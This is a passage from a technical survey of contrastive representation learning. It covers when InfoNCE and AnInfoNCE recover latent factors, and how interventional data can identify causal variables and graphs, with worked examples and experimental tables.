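*A Probabilistic Generalization of the Mazur-Ulam Theorem* (Zaliaduonis and Gatidis, 2026) supplies the remaining step. The exceptions to distance preservation have probability zero, so in three dimensions we can always choose four scenes, not all in one plane, such that $h$ preserves the distances among them and from each of them to almost every other scene. Because $h$ preserves the distances among the four scenes, exactly one rigid motion $H$ takes them to their images. For almost any other scene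 $z$, the points $h(z)$ and $H(z)$ have the same distances to the four images. Those four distances determine a point, so $h(z) = H(z)$. Since $h$ maps the sphere to itself, $H$ must be a rotation or reflection.

This proof uses neither derivatives nor continuity, which is a real gain, because common networks have kinks and a mixing function may have jumps.

### A map that beats every rotation

Now split the factors into a part $u$ that stays fixed within a pair and a part $v$ that varies, so that $z = (u, v)$ has length 1. The partner has the same $u$. Its $\tilde v$ has the same length as $v$ and follows a vMF distribution around it. Negatives still come from the whole sphere. Zaliaduonis and colleagues compare the identity with a map that shrinks the varying part and then restores the length:

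$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\sqrt{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lambda^2 \lVert v \rVert^2}}.$$

For $\lambda < 1$, this moves scenes towards those with $v = 0$ and changes the angles between them, so it is not a rotation. The two members of a pair have the same denominator, and the dot product of their representations is

$$\frac{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lambda^2\, v^\top \tilde v}{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lambda^2 \lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

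Unless $\tilde v = v$, the product $v^\top \tilde v$ is smaller than $\lVert v \rVert^2$, so the fraction grows as $\lambda$ falls. For $u = 0.6$, $v = (0.8, 0)$ and $\tilde v = (0.64, 0.48)$, the dot product is 0.872 when $\lambda = 1$, 0.882 when $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.938 when $\lambda = 0.5$.

Shrinking $v$ also worsens uniformity, because the representations no longer cover the sphere evenly. But an even spread minimizes the uniformity term, so the term is flat to first order near $\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda = 1 - \epsilon$, alignment improves in proportion to $\epsilon$, while uniformity worsens only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. For small enough $\epsilon$, $h_\lambda$ therefore has a lower loss than the identity, and so a lower loss than every rotation, since all rotations have the same loss as the identity.

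The result concerns the global minimum with unlimited negatives. More data or a larger network would therefore not restore the geometry.

### Five generators and one fixed coordinate

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested this on a sphere in three dimensions with five mixing functions. The simplest is the identity, where the observation is the latent vector itself. The others are a linear map to seven dimensions, a random invertible network, a "spiral" that twists the sphere around its axis, and "patches", which cuts the sphere into slices and rotates each by a different angle. The encoder was an ordinary network with five hidden layers, and the temperature was 0.3. The table gives R², averaged over five runs. In the last three columns, both members of every pair had the same first coordinate.

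| Mixing function | All coordinates vary | One fixed, InfoNCE | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, inverse encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The first row is the most striking because the encoder only had to copy its input, yet training led it away from that solution. The spiral's 0.72 is an exception, but it is unreliable because the standard deviation between runs was 0.33, and another set of runs with the same loss averaged 0.33.

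The final losses indicate what the network learned instead. With 2,000 candidates per anchor, a representation that covers the sphere evenly and is identical for both members of every pair has a loss of

$$\log 2000 + \log 4.20 - \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 5.70,$$

where 4.20 is the average exponentiated score of a negative. An exact rotation would have a loss of about 6.08, because the average dot product between partners is then only 0.89. With the identity as mixing function, the network's loss was 5.71.

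The network must therefore have reached almost perfect alignment, which is possible only if the representation does not depend on $v$. It did not represent the fixed coordinate $u$ linearly either. The three coordinates have equal variance, so if a linear regression could recover $u$ from the representation, R² would be at least 1/3. Presumably the network wound the single number $u$ around the sphere, like thread around a ball, to cover it evenly.

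This is compatible with the block recovery that von Kügelgen and colleagues proved, because an invertible function of the shared factors alone can still have an R² near zero. Their theorem does not strictly apply here, though, because the encoder has more output dimensions than there are shared factors. Someone who wants only the shared factors and can train a nonlinear readout may lose little, but anyone who relies on distances or needs the varying factors loses much more.

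In a ten-dimensional test with a linear mixing function, fixing one coordinate within each pair reduced R² from 0.97 to 0.02. R² then rose slowly as more coordinates were fixed, to 0.10 with five and 0.30 with nine. If the encoder had kept the fixed coordinates in linear form, R² would have been roughly 0.5 and 0.9 in those two cases. With all ten fixed, both members of a pair are the same scene, so the pairs contain no information about distances, and R² fell back to 0.03.

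### Changing the negatives

The corrected loss draws its negatives from scenes with the same $u$ as the anchor. Every candidate then shares the anchor's $u$, so shrinking $v$ does not lower the loss. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that every rotation minimises this loss if $\tau = 1/\kappa$. Other maps minimise it too. For example, rotating $v$ by an angle that depends on $u$ twists the sphere but preserves every dot product between scenes with the same $u$.

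With this loss, R² rose to between 0.60 and 0.65. Zaliaduonis and colleagues interpret this as partial recovery, which fits a theorem in which rotations are possible but not the only solutions. A more specific explanation is that the network probably kept the direction of $v$ and dropped $u$, the reverse of what it did under ordinary InfoNCE. In the theorem, the angle between $v$ and $\tilde v$ varies more on small circles than on large ones, but the experiments used the same spread of angles on every circle. With that sampling, an encoder that outputs only the direction $v/\lVert v \rVert$ has an R² of 0.62 and a corrected loss of about 6.69, compared with a loss of 6.82 for a rotation. These values closely match the R² of 0.63 and loss of 6.69 reported for the identity.

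Combining both kinds of negatives worked better for some mixing functions. At the best proportion, R² reached 0.82 for the patches and the spiral, but only 0.58 for the identity.

The correction is also hard to apply to real data, where $u$ is unknown. Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest using further augmentations of the anchor as negatives, since these retain whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. They regard the corrected loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic.

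### Encoders that cannot find the distorted solution

The inverse encoders in the last column of the table used ordinary InfoNCE and still scored at least 0.88. Zaliaduonis and colleagues designed each one to undo a particular mixing function. The encoder for the spiral contains the formula for the twist and the number of turns, and learns only how far to untwist each point. The one for the patches contains the number of slices and their angles. Designing these encoders required detailed knowledge of the mixing function, which no one has for photographs.

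These encoders had higher losses than the ordinary network, at 6.06 versus 5.71 for the identity and 6.08 versus 5.95 for the spiral. They recovered the factors because they could not express the distorted solutions. However, the encoder for the identity is a linear layer followed by normalisation, which can express $h_\lambda$. Its loss was slightly below the 6.08 of an exact rotation, so it may have learned a mild version of $h_\lambda$.

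Zaliaduonis and colleagues used SimCLR to train three encoders, each with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They expected a convolutional network (ResNet-18) to suit images best because its layers combine nearby pixels, followed by a vision transformer and then a plain network that treats the image as a list of numbers. Linear classification results on the representations followed that order under every set of augmentations. All three encoders did best with the full set, and the gap between the convolutional and plain networks widened considerably without random crops.

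This agrees with the theory, but it is indirect evidence. The latent factors of CIFAR-10 images are unknown, so the experiment measures only classification accuracy. Convolutional networks also tend to beat plain networks on images when trained with labels, where the diversity condition plays no part. Even the full set of augmentations presumably never turns a ship into a frog, so all three sets violate the condition, though they differ in how much else they vary.

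### Unequal variation is enough

The diversity condition is a weak safeguard because it concerns only which partners are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose one pair in a hundred comes from a vMF distribution on the whole sphere and $u$ stays fixed in the other ninety-nine. Every scene can now be a partner, so the condition holds. But $h_\lambda$ still does better than every rotation. In the vMF pairs, the average partner points in the same direction as the anchor, so shrinking $v$ slightly has no first-order effect on alignment. In the other ninety-nine, it improves alignment as before.

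Conversely, suppose that partners scatter equally in all directions but never beyond a certain distance. The condition then fails, but by the same symmetry $h_\lambda$ still has no first-order advantage. The shrinking map's advantage comes from some factors varying more than others. The full-support theorem avoids this problem only because of its vMF assumption.

### A distance with learned weights

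Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, allow every factor to vary by a different amount and change the loss to match. The factors are again uniform on a sphere, and the pair conditional is

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_i \Lambda_i (\tilde z_i - z_i)^2\right).$$

A large $\Lambda_i$ means that factor $i$ hardly changes within a pair. If all $\Lambda_i$ equal $\Lambda$, the distribution is vMF with $\kappa = 2\Lambda$. A factor that never changes would need an infinite $\Lambda_i$, so the model only approaches the case of fixed content.

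The form of the loss follows from the optimal score, which equals the log-density ratio plus a term that depends only on the anchor. Since the negatives are uniform, the score must be

$$-\sum_i \Lambda_i (\tilde z_i - z_i)^2 + c(z).$$

Ordinary InfoNCE can't match the weighted distance, because the dot product of two representations of length 1 depends only on the unweighted distance between them. The encoder would have to stretch the sphere of factors into an ellipsoid, which does not fit on the sphere of representations. If the score were a negative squared distance and the representations could have any length, the encoder could account for the weights by multiplying factor $i$ by $\sqrt{\Lambda_i}$.

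Rusak and colleagues therefore put the weights into the score. Their loss, AnInfoNCE (for "anisotropic"), replaces the dot product divided by $\tau$ with

$$-\sum_i \hat\Lambda_i \left(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\right)^2$$

and learns the positive weights $\hat\Lambda_i$ together with the encoder.

At the optimum, this score equals the required one. Setting $\tilde z = z$ gives $c(z) = 0$, so

$$\sum_i \hat\Lambda_i \left(h_i(\tilde z) - h_i(z)\right)^2 = \sum_i \Lambda_i (\tilde z_i - z_i)^2.$$

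After multiplying each coordinate by the square root of its weight, both sides are ordinary squared distances, so $h$ must be affine. It also maps the unit sphere to itself, which leaves only $h(z) = Hz$ with $H$ orthogonal. Write $\Lambda$ and $\hat\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrices of weights. Substituting $Hz$ into the equation gives

$$\Lambda = H^\top \hat\Lambda H.$$

The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvalues, so the learned weights are the true ones in some order. $H$ may reorder the factors and flip their signs, but it can mix only factors with equal weights. Rusak and colleagues call such a map block-orthogonal.

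For example, let two factors have weights 5 and 25. If the encoder rotated them by 45 degrees, the weights in the rotated coordinates would have to form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 15 & 10 \\ 10 & 15 \end{pmatrix},$$

up to the sign of the off-diagonal entries. That matrix is not diagonal, and AnInfoNCE permits only diagonal weights, so the rotation can't be optimal. With equal weights of 5, any rotation would do. If all weights differ, the encoder recovers every factor up to order and sign. The inequality that misleads ordinary InfoNCE thus helps identify the axes once the loss allows for it.

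### Simulated factors and generated digits

Rusak and colleagues first tested the AnInfoNCE loss on ten factors and a random invertible network. They fixed the weight of five factors at 5 and varied the weight of the other five. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups with high R² over a wide range of weights. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost none of the more variable group, with an R² near 0.

Ordinary InfoNCE can recover factors as noisy as the variable ones when all factors are equally noisy. In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations, it recovered all ten factors almost perfectly at $\kappa = 10$, which corresponds to a weight of 5 for every factor. InfoNCE seems to drop the variable factors only when others are more reliable, and a moderate difference can be enough. In the runs that Rusak and colleagues examined most closely, the second group had a weight of 25, which makes typical steps in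 the first group only about 2.2 times as large.

The next experiment replaced the random network with a decoder trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The decoder turns ten numbers, which are the known factors, into a realistic picture of a digit. Positive pairs still came from the formula for the pair conditional, not from altered pictures. With two groups of factors, the results were the same as before. Ordinary InfoNCE scored zero on the variable group, and nearest-neighbour classification of real digits using its representations also became less accurate.

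In the next test, all ten factors had different weights, evenly spaced from 5 up to a maximum.

| Largest weight | R², InfoNCE (%) | R², AnInfoNCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4 | 99.7 |
| 200 | 76.3 | 99.6 |

An average of 77% could mean that two of the ten factors are missing entirely. The weights AnInfoNCE learned were close to the true ones, except for those above 100.

One extension covers hard negatives, which are negative examples that resemble the anchor. If they follow the same kind of distribution around the anchor as the positives, but with weights $\Lambda_i^-$, the model learns the differences $\Lambda_i - \Lambda_i^-$. The theorem requires these differences to be nonzero, because a factor that varies equally in positives and negatives doesn't help to tell them apart.

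The other extension trains one encoder on several kinds of pairs, with a separate set of weights for each. This recovers every factor up to order and sign if no two factors have the same weight in every kind of pair. Rusak and colleagues tried it with 20 factors. Three had a weight of 400 throughout, and each of the other 17 had a weight of 15 in one kind and 250 in the other. R² was 0.48 with ordinary InfoNCE, 0.93 with AnInfoNCE and 0.98 with the combined loss.

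In all these experiments, the pair conditional had the form the loss assumes. With ordinary image augmentations, recovery is much less complete. A diagonal $\Lambda$ is a strong assumption, because it means that a change in one factor never makes a change in another more likely. But a crop that enlarges an object usually also moves it away from the centre. If such links make the true $\Lambda$ non-diagonal, the proof still gives an orthogonal $H$, so recovery is still linear. However, because $\Lambda = H^\top \hat\Lambda H$, the recovered coordinates then align with the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. One coordinate might represent a fixed combination of size and position, determined by the cropping rather than by how the scene was generated.

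## Whether the recovered factors are causal variables

Even exact linear recovery leaves open whether a representation contains causal variables. Most work on causality starts with the causal variables already given, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out. They call the discovery of such variables from low-level observations, such as pixels, causal representation learning. A contrastive encoder would achieve this if four things were true:

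- The representation is a linear function of the factors in the theorem.
- Those factors are the causal variables, and not some other set of numbers that determines the scene equally well.
- The user can undo the linear mixing and obtain each factor separately.
- The data show which factors cause which.

The theorems about linear recovery prove only that the representation is linear.

### How a rotation hides a cause

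Take the stagehand who picks the lamp's colour to suit the object. Let $z_1$ be the object's hue and $z_2$ the lamp's hue, both on a standardised scale, with

$$z_1 := u_1, \qquad z_2 := 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard normal noise. Each hue has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose the encoder rotates them by 45 degrees:

$$h_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

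The variances are $(1 + 1 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8$ for $h_1$ and $(1 + 1 - 1.6)/2 = 0.2$ for $h_2$. The covariance is half the difference between the variances of the two hues, which is zero, and for jointly normal variables this implies independence. R² is 1 and MCC is about 0.63, but anyone examining the coordinates would conclude that the scene contains two unrelated quantities.

If someone intervenes to fix the lamp's hue at $c$, the coordinates become $(z_1 + c)/\sqrt 2$ and $(c - z_1)/\sqrt 2$. Raising $c$ by 1 raises both of them by 0.71. For any fixed $c$ their sum is constant, so the two coordinates, which were independent before the intervention, are now perfectly negatively correlated. Neither is a causal variable, because neither has its own mechanism that someone could replace without disturbing the other.

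The test that Yao and colleagues suggest, which holds all other factors fixed, would catch this. Their score, T-MEX, applies the test to each pair of coordinate and factor and counts the results that differ from what the user intended. If each coordinate should measure one hue, the rotated representation scores 2. A correct representation would score at most 0.1 on average if the tests use the 5% level and never miss a real dependence. Like R² and MCC, T-MEX requires the true factors.

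Independence is a poor guide to causal variables. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) give the example of a sink and a mirror in a picture, which tend to occur together even though someone could remove either one and leave the other. They also show that if the causal model and the mixing are both linear, data without interventions always fit a model with independent factors. In the stagehand's case, the noise terms are such factors, because $u_1 = z_1$ and $u_2 = (z_2 - 0.8\,z_1)/0.6$ are linear functions of the hues. An encoder that outputs them also has an R² of 1. Independent component analysis after training would not help, since with non-Gaussian noise it would recover $u_1$ and $u_2$ rather than the hues.

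Separating the two hues would still not show which one causes the other. The joint distribution would be the same if the lamp's hue were the cause and the object's hue were $0.8\,z_2$ plus noise of the same size.

### What the uniform marginal allows

The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues requires the factors to be uniform on a sphere or a convex body. In a box, uniform factors are independent, so none can influence another in the way the stagehand's rule requires. Other convex bodies allow some causal influence. For example, let $z_1 := \sqrt{u_1}$ and $z_2 := z_1 u_2$, where the noise terms are now uniform between 0 and 1. The pair is then uniform over a triangle, and $z_1$ causes $z_2$, but only by setting its upper limit. More generally, if all the other factors are causes of a factor, it must be uniform over its possible range given their values, which excludes most mechanisms of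 interest.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the mixing function $g$ is arbitrary, so the factors can be redefined until they are uniform. Darmois's construction does this for the stagehand's hues. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, the ranks

$$r_1 = \Phi(z_1), \qquad r_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_2 - 0.8\,z_1}{0.6}\right) = \Phi(u_2)$$

are independent and uniform on a square. A modified renderer first turns the ranks back into hues and then draws the scene. The uniform marginal therefore excludes almost nothing by itself, since suitable coordinates exist for any smooth positive density.

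Such coordinates are not unique. Starting with the lamp gives $\Phi(z_2)$ and $\Phi((z_1 - 0.8\,z_2)/0.6)$, which are also independent and uniform. The two sets are not affine functions of each other, so an encoder can't be affine in both. The pair conditional determines which set, if any, the theorem applies to. If the conditional has the form $e^{-\delta}$ in one set of coordinates, up to normalisation, then by the theorem the encoder recovers that set up to an affine map. If the conditional has this form in none of them, the theorem does not apply.

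### When the pairs select the causal variables

Suppose each positive pair shows the stage on two successive nights. The noise terms change a little overnight, and the stagehand follows the rule again. When the object's hue rises by 0.1, the lamp's hue rises by 0.08 on average. The partners' hues therefore scatter along a slanted direction, but the ranks of their noise terms can scatter evenly. If they do, the encoder recovers those ranks, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $r_2$ measures how far the stagehand departed from the rule, not the lamp's hue. The usual score would barely reflect the difference, because a linear regression on the two ranks would still have an R² of about 0.95 for each hue.

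Suppose someone instead makes the pairs by recolouring the object and the lamp separately, so the lamp does not respond to the object. Partners then scatter evenly in the hues themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because the hues are not uniformly distributed, but Matthes and colleagues' theorem does if the loss includes their learned correction. The encoder is then affine in the hues, and it recovers each hue separately if the scatter and the loss share an exponent other than 2.

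Contrastive learning can thus recover dependent causal variables, but only if the process that creates the pairs perturbs those variables directly and in the way the loss assumes. Recolouring in this way is a small intervention on each variable. Ordinary augmentations are not guaranteed to meet these conditions, because a cropping routine, for example, is not defined in terms of the causes of the scene.

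### How interventions undo a linear mixture

If the representation is already linear in the causal variables, datasets with different interventions can supply the missing information. The stagehand's example is small enough to work through. The user sees only $h_1$ and $h_2$, in three datasets:

- The ordinary dataset follows the two equations above.
- In the second dataset, someone has raised the variance of the object's hue from 1 to 4, and the stagehand still follows the rule.
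- In the third dataset, the lamp's hue is drawn at random with variance 1, whatever the object's hue.

The third dataset contains a perfect intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes but may leave it random. (The second does too, trivially, because the object's hue has no causes.)

The useful quantity is the precision matrix $\Theta$, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Each causal equation contributes one term to it, so an intervention on one variable changes only one term. In terms of the hues, the differences from the ordinary dataset are

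$$\Theta_{\text{object}} - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{lamp}} - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} -1.78 & 2.22 \\ 2.22 & -1.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix for the object has rank 1, and the matrix for the lamp has rank 2. An invertible linear map does not change the rank, so the user finds the same ranks in the coordinates $h_1$ and $h_2$. Rank 1 means that the intervention hit a variable without causes. In those coordinates, the rank-1 matrix is

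$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.375 & 0.375 \\ 0.375 & -0.375 \end{pmatrix},$$

which involves only the combination $h_1 - h_2$. This is the object's hue, multiplied by $\sqrt 2$.

The third dataset now reveals the lamp's hue. The two hues are independent there, so the lamp's hue must be the combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that is uncorrelated with $h_1 - h_2$. That combination is $h_1 + h_2$. Finally, a regression of $h_1 + h_2$ on $h_1 - h_2$ in the ordinary dataset returns the stagehand's coefficient of 0.8. (The factor of $\sqrt 2$ is the same for both hues here. In general, the units of each variable remain unknown, and so does the coefficient's scale.)

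Squires and colleagues prove the general result that, if the causal model and the mixing are linear, ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each latent variable determine the causal graph, the unknown target of each intervention and the mixing, up to the names and units of the variables. The proof first identifies the variables without causes, whose matrices have rank 1, and then works down the graph.

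In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. Without the third dataset, a model with $u_1$ and $u_2$ as its factors would still fit, because changing the variance of the object's hue leaves the two noise terms independent. The user would again conclude that nothing on the stage influences anything else.

Soft interventions reveal less. Suppose the stagehand becomes less attentive, and the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The variable $z_2 + a z_1$ then has coefficient $0.8 + a$ before the intervention and $0.3 + a$ after it, and different values of $a$ fit the data equally well. A user who mistook this for a perfect intervention would identify $z_2 - 0.3\,z_1$ as the lamp's hue. Squires and colleagues show that soft interventions still reveal which variables are ancestors of which, provided the interventions change more than the size of the noise. Soft interventions do not reveal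 which ancestors act directly.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) uses statistics beyond means and covariances to extend the result for perfect interventions to models with more latent than observed variables. In these models, the method recovers the parameters, but it can't recover every factor of an individual scene because the mixing isn't injective.

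Real interventions may also target several variables at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) considers interventions that hold their targets constant. Such an intervention leaves a trace in the data that is sparsest when expressed in the true variables, so the method searches for the linear map that makes the traces sparse.

The amount of data needed is a practical obstacle. Squires and colleagues built a test model from measurements of gene activity in lung cancer cells and recovered it from simulated samples of one million to 100 million cells, while the original dataset has 90,000.

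Noise makes the factors even harder to estimate. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) assumes that the user already knows the causal graph and the intervention targets, and focuses on estimating the factors. Its method adjusts each noisy estimate towards values that are common under the same intervention. In simulations with four factors in a causal chain, the method was more accurate when it used the intervention labels than when it pooled all the data.

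Another test used real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, mixed artificially into 100 noisy variables. The method had roughly half the error of principal component analysis, but a version without intervention labels was competitive with it. The experiments had targeted only six of the 11 proteins, well short of one intervention per latent variable, which may be why the labels helped so little.

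Someone with a trained contrastive encoder could apply these linear methods to its outputs, which take the place of the observed variables. The outputs must then be linear in the latent factors on the intervened scenes too. A theorem about the training distribution doesn't guarantee this if an intervention produces hues that never occurred in training.

### Contrastive learning from interventions

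Interventions can also remove the need for a separate theorem about linear recovery. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) train a classifier to tell ordinary observations from those made under an intervention. The method needs only a dataset of ordinary observations and one for each intervention, not positive pairs of scenes.

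The premises are:

- The latent variables follow a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. They may influence each other in any pattern without cycles.
- The mixing function is injective and differentiable, and otherwise almost arbitrary.
- Each intervention changes the equation of one variable and adds no new causes. Every variable is the target of at least one intervention, and the user need not know which.

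Any two models that satisfy these premises and generate the same data are related by an invertible linear map. If all the interventions are perfect, the data also determine each variable up to order and scale, and the causal graph. If the interventions are soft and none changes only a variable's noise, the data determine which variables are ancestors of which others.

The information again comes from log-odds. Suppose that variable $z_t$ normally equals a weighted sum $a^\top z$ of its causes plus noise with variance $s^2$, and that a perfect intervention gives it mean $m$ and variance $v$ regardless of its causes. All other equations stay the same, so they cancel, as does the volume factor of the mixing function. The log-odds that an observation comes from the intervened dataset are

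$$\log \frac{p_{\text{int}}(x)}{p_0(x)} = -\frac{(z_t - m)^2}{2v} + \frac{(z_t - a^\top z)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The first square contains only the target, and the second contains the target and its direct causes. For the stagehand's lamp, with $m = 0$ and $v = 1$, the squares are $z_2^2$ and $(z_2 - 0.8\,z_1)^2$.

These squares force the recovery map to be linear. Suppose a second model explains all the data equally well, and let $h$ be the map from the true variables $z$ to those of the second model. Both models must give the same log-odds. Let $h_1$ be a variable that has no causes in the second model. If we ignore changes in the mean, the log-odds for its intervention contain only $h_1^2$, so $h_1(z)^2$ must be a quadratic function of the true variables.

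The quadratic function must be the square of a single weighted sum, and $h_1$ must be that sum or its negative. The function cannot be $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, for example, because $h_1$ would then equal $r$ or $-r$ at every point of the circle with radius $r$. Since $h_1$ is continuous, it could not switch sign along the circle, so it would never take one of the two values. But a normal variable takes every value. The next variable in the causal order appears in its log-odds together with $h_1$, already shown to be linear. Completing the square leads to the same kind of equation, although some cases need a separate argument. Repeating this shows that all of $h$ is linear. The results for linear mixtures then identify the individual variables.

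Time-contrastive learning used similar log-odds but recovered only the squares of such factors. Its encoder could output the squares. Here the outputs must be normally distributed variables that follow a causal model, and this requirement restores the signs.

### Where the interventional theorem fails

Buchholz and colleagues use counterexamples to test their assumptions. If every intervention on a variable that has causes changes only the size or mean of its noise, the data fit any causal graph, because such interventions give no information about how the variables influence each other.

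Interventions that hold a variable at a fixed value fail for a different reason. Suppose we have three datasets of two independent normal variables, one without intervention, one with $z_1 = 0$ and one with $z_2 = 0$. The intervened data lie on the two axes. An encoder can warp the inside of the four quadrants, leave the region near the axes unchanged, and still give all three datasets the expected distributions. This warping is impossible with linear mixing, so these interventions remain useful for an encoder that is already linear.

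One perfect intervention per variable is also not enough in general when the noise is uniform rather than Gaussian. Uniform is the distribution that Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem assumes for factors in a box. In another counterexample, two factors are uniform between −1 and 1, and each intervention widens one of them to between −3 and 3. The same data fit both a model with two independent factors and a model in which the first causes the second, and the map between the two models is not linear.

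A linear Gaussian model cannot represent a nonlinear relationship between variables. For example, it could not describe a stagehand who used warm light for both very red and very blue objects, and cooler light for those in between.

### Learning the graph from simulated interventions

In the experiments, all the classifiers share one encoder. Each classifier's last layer has the form of the log-odds above, and the learned weights on the causes give an estimate of the graph. Extra penalties discourage cycles and unnecessary links. Buchholz and colleagues used one perfect intervention per variable, and each intervention also shifted the variable's mean.

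The table gives their results for random graphs. A graph error is a missing or extra link, and a reversed link counts as two errors. In the ball images, two latent variables give each ball's position.

| Observations | Latent variables | Graph errors | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 variables from a random network | 5 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 100 variables from a random network | 5 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
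| 20 variables from a random network | 10 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 100 variables from a random network | 10 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Images of 2 balls | 4 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Images of 5 balls | 10 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Images of 10 balls | 20 | 11.0 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

A variational autoencoder trained on the same data never had an MCC above 0.62, or above 0.31 on images. The contrastive method benefits from the interventions. The graphs with four or five variables are easier to recover than they look, though, because every pair of variables is linked and the method only has to find the direction of each link. With 20 variables, an empty graph would have had 37.2 errors on average, so the method's 11.0 is a partial success.

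Correlated factors can make MCC misleadingly high, but comparing it with R² suggests that this is a minor problem here. The square of the MCC is roughly the share of variance that each matched coordinate explains alone. For the random networks, it is within about 0.02 of R², so the other coordinates explain almost no additional variance. The gap is largest for two balls, where the squared MCC is 0.76 and R² is 0.84, which indicates some remaining mixing.

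The shifts in the mean are important for training, though not for the theorem. Without them, the log-odds contain only squared terms, and Buchholz and colleagues report that training often fails to find the best solution. In one such test, where the true mixing was linear, the nonlinear encoder had an MCC of 0.05, while a linear encoder reached 0.90. The nonlinear encoder may have learned the size of each variable but not its sign, which would give an MCC close to zero.

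### Uses that need only linear recovery

Many users of a representation never intervene on anything. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that affine recovery is often enough in practice, because the representation serves as input to another task. A linear regression on the representation can predict any quantity that is linear in the factors, however the representation mixes them. This also holds after the distribution of the factors changes. For example, if a new stagehand follows a different rule, the object's hue can still be read from $h_1 - h_2$.

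A good predictor may not need the factors to be separable. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a network that predicts the next frame of a video. In a video of a moving person, the position of one joint constrains the others within the same frame. A representation that blends the joints can predict the next frame well, but it does not show how one joint would respond if someone held another still.

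They also varied the training task while keeping the causal constraints on the representation fixed. Contrastive learning did best of the six tasks on both datasets, with an R² of 0.92 on videos of robots and 0.94 on images of a ball on a slope. But MCC was only 0.36 and 0.62, so the coordinates matched individual factors poorly.

Some causal questions need no more than affine recovery either. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider an observed action $A$ that influences the latent factors, which in turn influence an outcome $Y$:

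$$Z := M_0 A + V, \qquad X := g(Z), \qquad Y := \ell(Z) + U.$$

The task is to predict the average outcome for a value of $A$ that never occurred in training. Regressing $Y$ on $A$ can't do this, because the training data don't determine the curve outside the observed range.

Suppose there is one factor, $Z := A + V$, where $V$ is standard normal and the observed actions $A$ range from 0 to 1. Let the average outcome for a given $Z$ be $Z^2$, and let the representation be $2Z + 3$. Regressing the representation on the action gives its average as $2A + 3$, and a second regression gives the average outcome as a function of the representation. For $A = 3$, the representation would be $9 + 2V$, and the predicted outcome is the average of $(3 + V)^2$, which is 10. This is correct because the 2 and the 3 in the representation cancel out. With a nonlinear representation such as $Z^3$, the first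 regression would fail because the average is not linear in $A$, so a straight line fitted between 0 and 1 would be wrong at $A = 3$.

The method works because $V$ sometimes pushes $Z$ to 3 or beyond even when $A$ is at most 1. It also allows hidden common causes of $Z$ and $Y$, but the second regression must then include an estimate of $V$. It requires at least as many action variables as factors, an action that moves the factors linearly, and a $V$ that can take any value. Saengkyongam and colleagues train an autoencoder rather than a contrastive encoder, but the extrapolation step relies only on the representation being affine.

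They regard direct interventions on $Z$ as ill-defined, because nobody observes $Z$, and treat the actions as the only things anyone can set. A user whose actions are all recorded then has much less need to separate the factors. This view does not help someone who wants to know whether the object's hue influences the lamp's hue.

### Uses that need more

Yao and colleagues call a representation causally valid for a given calculation if it can replace the true variables without changing the result. By this definition, whether the recovered factors count as causal variables depends on the calculation they are used for.

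| Use | What the representation must provide |
|---|---|
| Predicting a quantity that is linear in the factors | All factors up to an affine map |
| Predicting the effect of an unseen value of an observed action | All factors up to an affine map, under Saengkyongam and colleagues' conditions |
| Adjusting for several common causes of a treatment and an outcome | A block with those causes alone, up to any invertible map |
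| Using a latent factor as an instrument | That factor alone, possibly warped |
| Finding out which factors cause which | Each factor separately, plus interventions or further assumptions |
| Estimating the average effect of one latent factor on another | Each factor separately, in known units, plus the usual causal assumptions |

An analyst can adjust for common causes of the treatment and the outcome even if those causes are mixed with each other, because adjustment only compares cases in which all of them are equal, and any invertible map preserves equality. But they must not be mixed with the treatment. An encoder whose output is an affine function of all the factors together does not meet this condition until someone separates the common causes from the other factors.

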